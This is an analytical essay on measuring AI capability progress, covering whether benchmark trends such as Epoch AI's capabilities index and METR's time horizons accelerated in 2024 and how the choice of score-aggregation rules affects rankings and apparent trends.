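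The kind of work probably matters more. A typical GDPval task ends in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which language models produce easily. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may need a 3D model, a working game or a video whose parts all match, and agents in 2025 often delivered corrupt or incomplete files. The tests of success also differ. GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's, and another professional of equal skill would win or tie only a little more than half the time. The Remote Labor Index tests whether the work would satisfy a reasonable client, which nearly all competent freelancers should be able to do. A score of 39% is therefore fairly close to the human level on GDPval but would be far below it on the Remote Labor Index.

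Both scores can be accurate for the same model and still suggest very different rates of progress. On a logistic scale with a slope of 1, a one-unit gain would raise GPT-5 from 39% to 63% on GDPval, but only from 1.7% to 4.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Later results followed this pattern. OpenAI reported 70.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 3.75%, or nine projects, up from the six Manus had completed.

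An employer can also test models on its own work instead of sampling tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI in November. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two lead its capabilities index. Epoch AI is a single research organisation, so its tasks cover a much narrower range of work than either suite. A pass mark that no model reaches also can't show how quickly models are approaching it.

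## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The ECI and METR's time horizon both began rising faster at some point in 2024. The ECI is built from dozens of existing benchmarks and the time horizon from tasks that METR timed people doing, so their agreement seems to be good evidence that AI progress accelerated, though much weaker evidence if the two measures share a fault.

### A break in April 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines to the leading models' scores, one before a break and one after it. It estimated the date of the break from the data as April 2024. Scores rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. The paper counted a change as an acceleration only if the pace at least doubled, so this one fell just short of that threshold.

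The paper also tested the method on simulated scores from models that improved at a constant rate. The method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on how noisy the scores were and how long the record was. A line that can bend anywhere will nearly always fit noisy points better than a straight one, so the best fit usually has a bend even when the rate of improvement is constant. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance of an acceleration, and assumed the method never misses a real one, should be only about 72% sure after it reports one.

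Benchmark difficulty rose steadily in these simulations, so they show how often random noise can look like an acceleration, but not how often a change in the kind of benchmark can.

Epoch AI later found that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in the same month, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The ECI result isn't an independent check on the paper, because the ECI uses the same method and largely the same data.

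The scores from before 2024 are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and Claude 3 Opus, the best model of February 2024, scored 126.6, a rise of about 4 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November 2025, a rise of 16 points a year. But the interval around GPT-3.5's score ran from 104 to 122. If its true score was at the bottom of that range, the earlier pace was 11 points a year and the speed-up was only 1.4-fold, compared with sevenfold if it was at the top.

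### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a more careful attempt in April, using four measures to test whether progress had sped up relative to a single straight line.

| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | A broad mix of benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
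| Mathematics index | Questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | No |

The study fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a finite date. Another candidate was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.)

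To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data, used it to predict later scores, then added one more data point and repeated. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months. This is a better test than fit to all the data, since a flexible curve can follow past noise closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI also selected models in four ways, partly to check that more frequent releases weren't making progress look faster, and the conclusions held each time.

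The pair of lines gave the best predictions across the three measures that sped up. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study couldn't give an exact growth rate. According to the study, the change also coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and with models using more computation on each question. "Reasoning" is therefore a loose label for several changes that arrived within a few months.

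A single straight line best predicted progress on WeirdML. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused on these conditions in training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change in pace.

Epoch AI cautioned that the three measures that showed faster progress focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have deliberately tried to improve their models at both. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

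### How much depends on GPT-4

By September 2026, Epoch AI had enough scores to refit the two ECI lines. The best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the best non-reasoning models by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025.

When the first reasoning models came out, their line was already 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. The two lines would meet in February 2024 if extended backwards. A method that fits two connected lines can therefore put the break months before the first reasoning model, which may be why the paper's break fell in April.

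The early date may also be due to GPT-4, the first of the ten non-reasoning models in the fit, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. Almost a year later, Claude 3 Opus scored only 126.5, but over the following year the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points. Without GPT-4, the fitted line rises 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4. Reasoning models would then have improved 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models, instead of 2.2 times.

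GPT-4 belongs in the fit because its long lead is part of the history. But the refit suggests that much of the speed-up occurred among non-reasoning models from spring 2024 onwards. GPT-4's score may also be too high. The June 2023 version scored 121.9, and if the March version was at that level, progress during the slow year would have been at an ordinary pace.

### Reasoning tests for reasoning models

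Testing a curve on later data can't reveal a fault in the scale, because the fault affects the later data too. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the apparent acceleration may come from such a fault, and sums up the suspicion as "You start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models". Designers released many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning.

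The newer benchmarks also have steeper slopes, so they separate models more sharply. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model series that improves by one unit of capability a year takes 2.8 years to go from a score of 20% to 80%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1.5, the same series takes 1.8 years. Anyone who assumed the two benchmarks were equally steep would conclude that AI had improved 1.5 times as fast on the second.

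The ECI doesn't make that mistake directly, because it estimates a slope for each benchmark. If it got every slope right, steeper benchmarks would cause no false acceleration. When Lewis ran the index's code, benchmarks released since 2024 came out about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. Without the code's penalty, which holds the slopes down, they came out about twice as steep as older ones. If the true ratio is 2 and the index uses 1.5, steady progress would seem to speed up by a third. This crude calculation from two averages suggests that the penalty alone can't account for a near doubling in pace.

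A change in what the benchmarks test could create a larger apparent speed-up. If AI's knowledge improved steadily by one unit a year and its reasoning by two, an index that relied on knowledge tests until 2024 and on reasoning tests afterwards could go from one unit a year to two, although neither ability had accelerated. Having many models take both kinds of test would help, because their scores could show that two units on the reasoning tests correspond to one on the knowledge tests. But most models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks, and old models score close to zero on the hardest ones.

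### The same fault in the time horizon

METR's tasks change in a similar way as they get longer. The shortest quarter or so are single steps of software work from SWAA, and most of the rest are longer, multi-step tasks from HCAST. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 12% to 36%, a gain of 24 percentage points, compared with 5 on a one-step task.

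Lewis notes that the share of METR's tasks that leading models complete starts rising faster at about 25%, the point where they have finished the SWAA tasks and further gains come from HCAST. The logarithm of the time horizon closely follows that share, so the horizon starts growing faster at about the same point. On this view, the ECI and the horizon both sped up in 2024 because both began to depend on tests that distinguish more sharply between models.

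The argument also explains why Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell when METR changed the model's results to show it passing every short task. If one curve has to fit two sets of tasks with different slopes, removing the failures on short tasks lets the curve follow the steeper set.

A steeper slope alone shouldn't affect the time horizon much, because changing the slope doesn't move the curve's 50% point. The distortion comes only from fitting one curve to both sets, so it is probably smaller than in raw scores.

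Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data rules out a related explanation for the bend in METR's chart, that leading models were passing through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. They estimated each model's ability without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. (R² is the share of variation in one quantity that another accounts for, and 1 is a perfect match.) The reanalysis gives every task the same slope, though, so it doesn't test the difference between SWAA and HCAST.

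### Do the index and the horizon confirm each other?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared its capability scores with the logarithm of METR's time horizons. It used about 60% of the models to fit a formula for converting one into the other, and tested the formula on the rest. The R² was 0.85, better than most single benchmarks achieved. (The median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.)

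Such a close match shows that the two measures put models in much the same order and at roughly similar distances, but it is very weak evidence that both sped up. Any two measures that rise over the same years will match well, even if only one of them accelerates. For example, if one series runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and another runs 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, only the second doubles its pace halfway, yet the R² between them is 0.97.

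The sizes and dates of the two breaks are more informative. Under the paper's conversion formula, the ECI's acceleration implies that the doubling time for time horizons fell from 6.4 months to 3.3. METR's original study reported a possible drop from 7 months to 4, which is fairly close. But Epoch AI's later figures were a 90% speedup in April for the ECI and a 40% speedup in October for time horizons. Both series have so few record-setting models that the six-month gap could easily be due to chance, as could the earlier agreement.

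The two measures also overlap. Both include a lot of programming, use tasks with answers that a computer can check, and follow models from the same few companies. Both would show faster progress if reinforcement learning made models improve faster on such tasks, or if Lewis is right. Their agreement makes a fluke in one dataset less likely, but it doesn't establish which explanation is right or whether AI sped up at other kinds of work.

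### How strong is the case for a bent scale?

Lewis calls the evidence "far from conclusive". Newer benchmarks could really be steeper, and the index could be correcting for this and measuring capabilities accurately. Older benchmarks might also look less steep only because most of the models people test are recent and score close to the maximum on them.

The WeirdML result doesn't help much either. Lewis thinks it supports his account, since WeirdML is a single benchmark with a gentle slope and no change of content, so a fault in the scale wouldn't bend its trend line. But the line would also be straight if Epoch AI is right that companies hadn't trained models for WeirdML's unusual conditions. The mathematics index is also ambiguous. Its only benchmark from before 2024, MATH Level 5, has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the others, which fits Lewis's account, but mathematics is also where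 one would expect reinforcement learning to help most.

A defender of the indexes could argue that the change in tests is not a fault. Difficult work usually takes more steps than easy work. Drafting a complex contract, for example, requires keeping many clauses consistent, while looking up a court's address requires only one fact. If the most valuable tasks demand more reasoning, an index that shifts towards reasoning as models improve is measuring the abilities that matter most.

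This seems right, but it changes the claim to one that AI began to improve faster at valuable work, which mathematics problems can't establish by themselves. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would be better evidence, but both date from autumn 2025, and their published scores start after the supposed break. To test the claim, someone would have to run models from 2023 and early 2024 on them.

Over the last two years, models went from failing most competition mathematics problems to solving famous open ones. It is hard to believe that nothing changed, although a steady pace could also have produced these results, since constant improvement passes one impressive threshold after another. The scores make it more likely than not that progress in mathematics and programming sped up, though the pace may have fallen well short of doubling, and they provide little evidence about other work.

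### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, drew a very different conclusion from METR's data. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which implies that progress was already slowing when the paper came out eight months later.

The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. So a 10% error on GPT-5's 138-minute horizon counts for more than a twofold error on GPT-4's. The S-curve therefore mostly describes the last few models, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

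Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a slowdown. In their second model, a system's capability is its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. Basic ability passed its steepest point in November 2024, just as reasoning took off. They agree with Epoch AI that reasoning models mattered a great deal, but think these models sustained progress that would otherwise have slowed. The boost from reasoning would pass its steepest point in June 2026, and growth would then level off unless another breakthrough arrived.

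The first curve was wrong. An S-curve of this kind is steepest at half its final height, and GPT-5 reached 138 minutes two months after the curve's steepest point, so the ceiling must have been about four and a half hours at most. By November 2026, models were completing tasks in METR's new suite that take people about a working week. The second model's forecast diverged from METR's in early July 2026, and a doubling time of 3.6 months in November doesn't look like levelling off. Ge and colleagues could answer that a new breakthrough has happened, but the model provides no way to distinguish a breakthrough from an error in its forecast.

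### Anthropic's slope ratios

Anthropic uses the same kind of calculation to monitor whether progress among its own models is speeding up. It computes a version of the ECI from public and internal benchmarks, fits one line up to a chosen model (the break point) and another after it, and divides the second slope by the first. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety, gave results for more than one break point.

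| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | about 4.3 |

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the pace counts as a dramatic acceleration. Whether Mythos Preview's ratio falls above or below that mark depends on the break point.

The larger figure covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A slope of 67.4 points a year means a rise of about 11 points in that time. If Anthropic had finished the same model two months later, the slope would have been about 34 and the ratio just over 2. Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by its human researchers, not to AI speeding up its own development.

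The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came nine days after Mythos Preview, instead measured the jump by extending the earlier trend, now estimated at 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above, or about one month ahead. This way of reporting a jump seems better because it doesn't turn a single result into a yearly rate.

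Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview and only record scores count. This rule is reasonable for tracking the best available model, but it means that one strong model can raise the ratio and weaker models released later won't change it.

Epoch AI's public index covers later progress, though it doesn't include Mythos Preview. The best Claude score in the index rose from 155.0 for Opus 4.6 in February to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June, a rate of 22 points a year. No Claude model had beaten that score by mid-August, so the rate from February to mid-August was 14.5 points a year. Fable 5 was the highest-scoring model from any company and was within a point of the trend for reasoning models, so the index shows no second acceleration through mid-August. Extending the trend line gives a best score of about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% interval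 from 165 to 175. A score well above that range would suggest that the pace had changed again.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would give old and new models the same tasks, the same software and the same number of attempts. The tasks would need to range from very easy to very hard, and researchers would sort them beforehand by how many steps of reasoning they require.

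| Test | If AI sped up generally | If it sped up only at reasoning | If the scale is bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks, sorted by steps of reasoning | Every group speeds up | Only tasks with many steps speed up | No group speeds up |
| Index refitted using benchmarks with similar slopes and content | The break remains | The break remains only with reasoning benchmarks | The break shrinks or disappears |
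| Simulated steady progress, scored on benchmarks that change as the real ones did | The method rarely finds a break as large as the real one | The method rarely finds a break as large as the real one | The method often finds a break as large as the real one |

Lewis points out that the second test uses fewer benchmarks, which makes the index noisier, so a real break could disappear for lack of data. Researchers could check for this by removing the same number of benchmarks at random and seeing how often the break still appears.

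Even on a fixed set of tasks, progress can falsely appear to speed up if many of the tasks are similarly difficult. Researchers can check for this by comparing leading models with weaker ones that reach the same scores later. A speed-up caused by the choice of tasks will appear in both groups at the same score, whatever the date, while one caused by a new training method will appear in each group when its developers adopt the method.

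Meta's Llama models are a rough example of a series that slowed down. Their best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points a year from February 2023 to July 2024, when it reached 129, and then by only 6 points a year, to 133 in April 2025. The leading models sped up as they passed through the same range in 2024, so that part of the scale doesn't make every series accelerate. One company's record is weak evidence, since Meta may have been catching up at first. But its older models are free to download, so researchers can still run them on new tasks, unlike private models that companies have withdrawn.

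## Rules for combining scores, compared

Even if researchers ran every old model on every new test, they would still have to choose a rule for combining the scores. Suppose an old model scores 90% on an easy test, 40% on a medium one and 2% on a hard one, and a new model scores 96%, 38% and 6% on the same tests.

| | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 40% | 2% | |
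| New model | 96% | 38% | 6% | |
| Change in points | +6 | −2 | +4 | Average rises from 44 to 46.7 |
| New score divided by old | 1.07 | 0.95 | 3.00 | Geometric mean rises by 45% |
| Change in log-odds | +0.98 | −0.08 | +1.14 | Mean log-odds rise by 0.68 |

The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product. The odds of success are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed, so a score of 90% gives odds of 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the mean log-odds rise by 0.68, the odds have roughly doubled on a typical test.

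### What each rule assumes about a gain

An average gives every percentage point the same weight, so a rise from 2% to 3% counts as much as a rise from 95% to 96%. This suits a customer who pays the same fee for every task solved.

A geometric mean gives equal weight to equal percentage increases, so going from 1% to 2% raises it as much as going from 45% to 90%. Nearly all of the 45% rise in the example comes from the hard test. The rule suits a project with three stages that all have to succeed. If the scores were independent chances of getting through each stage, the chance of finishing would triple from 0.7% to 2.2%.

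Log-odds scoring counts every doubling of the odds equally, whether the score rises from 2% to about 4%, from 50% to 67% or from 90% to 95%. This amounts to using the logistic curve from Epoch AI's index with the same slope for every test.

The geometric mean also gives a different result when it is applied to failure rates instead of success rates. When the failure rates go from 10%, 60% and 98% to 4%, 62% and 94%, their geometric mean falls by 27%, and this time the easy test accounts for nearly all of the change. Log-odds avoid this problem because they treat successes and failures symmetrically.

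*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay et al., 2021) suggests using the geometric mean to correct averages that give extra weight to tests with more room for improvement. In the example, the geometric mean makes this imbalance worse, because the hard test has the most room for improvement and gets almost all the influence.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small changes in very low scores. If the hard test had 100 questions and the old model had got one right instead of two, the geometric mean would have risen by 82% instead of 45%. The rise in the average would only go from 2.7 points to 3.0, and the rise in mean log-odds from 0.68 to 0.91. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other scores are, and the log-odds are undefined.

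The median has the opposite fault of ignoring the extremes. In the example, it falls from 40 to 38 even though the new model is better on two of the three tests. But researchers have sometimes had good reason to prefer it. Dehghani and colleagues note that in a suite of Atari games, AI agents beat human scores by orders of magnitude on a few games, and those games dominate the mean.

### Adding a third year

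The choice of rule can also affect whether progress appears to be speeding up. Suppose the next model, a year later, scores 97%, 50% and 9%. The average rises by 5.3 points, compared with 2.7 the year before, so by that measure the pace has about doubled. But the geometric mean rises by 26%, compared with 45% the year before, and the mean log-odds rises by 0.41, compared with 0.68, so by those measures the pace has slowed.

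The table below divides the second year's gain by the first year's, so a number above 1 means acceleration. (For the geometric mean, it compares growth in the logarithm.)

| Change to the suite | Average | Geometric mean | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Drop the easy test | 7.5 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Drop the medium test | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Drop the hard test | 3.3 | 21.5 | 0.88 |
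| Split the medium test into two similar halves | 4.7 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Give the medium test three fifths of the weight | 10.0 | 1.23 | 1.18 |

The three models rank in the same order in all 18 cases, but the trend does not hold across them. The speed-up in the average depends on the medium test, where scores fell slightly before rising by 12 points, and the slowdown in the geometric mean depends on the hard test.

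The slowdown in log-odds remains when any one test is removed, but disappears under the last change of weights. It is the most robust of the three results here, though it could easily be fragile with other scores. Its robustness also doesn't show that doubling the odds is the right unit of progress.

### Ranks and win rates

Someone who doubts that points on different tests are comparable can combine the models' rankings on each test instead of their scores. A common method is the win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, ranks models by win rate.

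A model's win rate depends on which other models it is compared with. In the table below, models A and B are scored on five tests, and then model C is added.

| | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Order on three of the tests | A, B | A, B, C |
| Order on the other two tests | B, A | B, C, A |
| A's win rate | 60% | 60% |
| B's win rate | 40% | 70% |

Model C is worse than B on every test, and A and B have the same scores as before. But B now wins seven of its ten comparisons and A wins six, so B overtakes A.

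The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that problems of this sort are unavoidable in voting. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to AI by treating models as candidates and tests as voters. With three or more models, no rule that combines rankings into one consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions:

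- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- A model that beats another on every test ranks above it overall.
- No single test settles every comparison.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each test.

Win rates don't meet the last condition. Majority voting, in which A ranks above B if it wins on more tests, does meet it but may not produce a consistent ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because they use the size of the gaps as well as the order. Adding C wouldn't change the averages of A and B, but those averages make sense only if a point on one test is comparable to a point on another.

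*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in HELM's results for the 57 subjects of MMLU, comparing models on accuracy, speed and answer length. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so majority voting produced a cycle instead of a ranking. In world history, adding Llama-2 to a ranking of 15 models moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus, although Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15.

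A search for failures found circles in 51 subjects and reversals in 44. Because the search targeted such cases, the counts show that most subjects contain a failure, but not that a typical ranking fails. Across many combinations of models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time. The rate was 100% with three measures of accuracy and 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

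Majority voting always gives a consistent ranking when the number of measures is odd and the models can be ordered, for example from small to large, so that scores on each measure peak at one point and fall with distance from it in either direction. This is one of several conditions that guarantee consistency, and Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking for such patterns before publishing a ranking.

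Win rates are no use for measuring the pace of AI progress. A new model that beats every other model on every test has a win rate of 100%, whether it wins by one point or fifty.

Lewis points out that ranks have a similar fault. Releasing one large upgrade adds one to the highest rank, but releasing the same improvement in 100 small steps adds 100. Yet Lewis found that ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks on the index, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of ECI scores. The shape of the ECI chart therefore provides little evidence about the size of each step.

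### When the choice of tests decides the winner

Dehghani and colleagues showed in 2021 how much a ranking can depend on the choice of tests. They averaged the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, over every possible set of four tasks. Six different models came first across the 70 sets, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed from one another in the top three places.

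They did the same with Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs. In two of the four cases they list, leaving out one task changed the winner. In one of those two, the new winner hadn't been in the top three on the full suite.

Zhang and Hardt later measured this kind of fragility in 18 rankings. For each one, they calculated how much the order of the models varied from test to test, then searched for the change that would disturb the overall ranking most without altering the order on any single test. For the seven rankings based on average scores, they simulated replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test, which has the same effect as giving it less weight. For the eleven rankings based on win rates, they added weaker models.

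The more the tests disagreed, the more the ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96 for average scores and 0.61 for win rates. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks range from common sense to mathematics, changing the tasks' weights could reverse the order of 54% of model pairs, compared with 11% on GLUE, whose tasks are more alike.

These are worst cases, and the weights could differ by a factor of about 100. When no task could count more than twice as much as another, the changes reversed the order of 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The models were also the top 100 out of thousands, so many probably had similar scores.

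A stable ranking isn't always a good sign, because a suite made of one test copied twenty times would give a perfectly stable ranking but measure only one thing. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) looks for small sets of datasets that preserve the ranking of models on a larger set. The smaller set saves time but keeps any bias the larger one had.

The choice of tests matters less when comparing models from different years. The SuperGLUE comparison included many variants of similar designs, so small differences decided the winner. GPT-5 would beat GPT-3 on nearly any set of tests, though the size of its lead would vary.

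### One ability or several

Another approach is to estimate how many underlying abilities would explain the scores. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham tried this with the data behind the ECI. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

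The first component accounted for about half of the variation. All the benchmarks had positive weights in it, so it resembles a general capability score. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

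Burnham describes two possible reasons for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. He sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world.

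In a deep world, the trend on a few good benchmarks would apply to other work too, but in a contingent world it would apply only to tasks that developers had chosen to improve. A shift in their priorities could then look like a change in the overall pace of AI progress.

The results of analyses like Burnham's depend on which models and tests they include. The ADeLe Team, which developed a system for rating what each test question demands, points out that earlier studies variously found one, two, or three general abilities. The team notes that an ability shared by every model in a sample explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis can't detect it. For example, if all models learned to write grammatical English, grammar would disappear from the results.

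A summer 2026 version of the ECI estimates four abilities, which roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores better than a version with one ability, but it also shows how hard it is to estimate several abilities from existing data. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities.

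One assumption that fixed this was that each new model in a family tends to be better than the last, by an amount that grows with the time between releases. This is reasonable for describing individual models, but it builds some steady progress into the results, so the four trends are not independent evidence of steady progress.

### Separating capability from size

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so what looks like a general ability could partly reflect size. Kearns (2025) examined this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using scores on 19 reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict, so the tasks still had a lot in common after accounting for size.

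In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In Kearns's preferred version, which includes model size and converts scores to log-odds, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

Kearns also tried log-odds without including size, and the largest two factors then accounted for 41% and 37%, almost the same as with size included. The change of scale, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have split the dominant factor, so even the number of important abilities can depend on the scale.

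Adjusting scores for model size is useful for finding out whether two tests measure related abilities, but it is wrong for measuring the total pace of progress because it removes the gains from building larger models.

### What twenty similar trends are worth

Scores on Epoch AI's benchmarks are fairly well correlated. Epoch AI compared more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

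Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task. Suppose five models, in order of release, score 5%, 20%, 45%, 80% and 85% on one test and 3%, 15%, 40%, 75% and 70% on another. The rank correlation is 0.9, although the tests rank the two newest models in opposite order. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and this range raises their correlation with other measures.

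High correlations are not bad in themselves. If twenty tests measured the same ability and each had its own random errors, averaging them would cancel most of the errors. The problem is errors that the tests share. If *n* tests have equally large errors, and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of *r*, the average is only as accurate as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent tests. For twenty tests and a correlation of 0.3, this is 20/6.7, or about three. Even a thousand tests would be worth only 3.3.

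An error here is the difference between a test's trend and the trend we want to measure, such as how fast AI is improving at work in general. These errors are likely to be correlated because most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can grade, and developers train for similar tasks. Epoch AI's figure of 0.73 can't be used as *r*, since it also reflects real differences in ability between models. But Lizka's guess that twenty benchmarks may be worth about three would be right even if *r* were only 0.3.

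### Predicting scores on unseen tasks

If a combined score measures something general, it should help predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't taken. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collecting the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks.

The researchers used 55 of the models to estimate how difficult each question was and which abilities it required. Their method describes each model by one general ability and three additional ones. They then tested the other ten models on a few questions each, choosing each question based on the model's previous answers. After 16 questions, the method predicted those models' scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the models.

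The method with several abilities did better than the method with one, and its advantage grew as the questions covered more tasks. This suggests that the additional abilities are real enough to be useful. But when the researchers chose all the questions in advance, the two methods did about equally well with up to 32 questions, and a simple regression for each task did best with 1,024.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result about the number of abilities. With only six benchmarks, a separate one-ability scale for each worked better than a shared scale or one with several abilities. The method accounts for each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates models. It predicted a model's rank on a second, related benchmark more accurately than methods that count every question equally. The results may differ because of the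 variety of tasks, since a handful of tests provides little information about several abilities.

The ADeLe Team defined 18 abilities in advance, including attention, reasoning and various kinds of knowledge, and rated how much of each a question requires. On tasks not used in fitting, they paired questions a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong, and measured how often their method predicted a higher chance of success for the correctly answered one. The figure ranged from 73% to 85% across 15 models, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the ratings don't depend on which models take the test, the scale should not shift as AI improves. But experts still had to choose the abilities and define the levels, and the steps between levels may not be equal.

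Kearns's method also predicted left-out tasks better than a rival method, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 1.47. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 tasks.

These results have limited relevance to the pace of progress. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, the 112 tasks were new to the ten models, but the method already had data on how 55 other models did on them. The researchers also divided the models at random instead of by date and left reasoning models out of the main analysis, though a preliminary check suggested that the method would work for those too. A more relevant test would use only the scores of models released before some date to predict the scores of later ones.

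An average error of 7 points is also larger than many of the gaps between rival models. As with the ECI, even perfect predictions wouldn't show that equal steps in the ability score represent equally large improvements.

The method could still help measure progress by making tests cheaper, which would make it easier to run old models on the same questions as new ones. Krumdick and colleagues reached the same accuracy with 85% less text for a model to process when they also accounted for each question's cost.

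### Ranking models, dating a change and measuring speed

Almost any of these rules works for ranking models released several years apart. For models with similar performance, a single ranking is often unjustified. Under majority voting, at least, adding a weaker third model can't reverse the order of two others. When Gordienko and colleagues applied majority voting to 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tasks, it produced a complete ranking on 40, a clear winner on another 21, and a shortlist on 18 of the remaining 19.

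Win rates are a poor choice for any list that people will keep adding to. A factor model is better when AI models have taken different tests, but it can rank specialised models unfairly low. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

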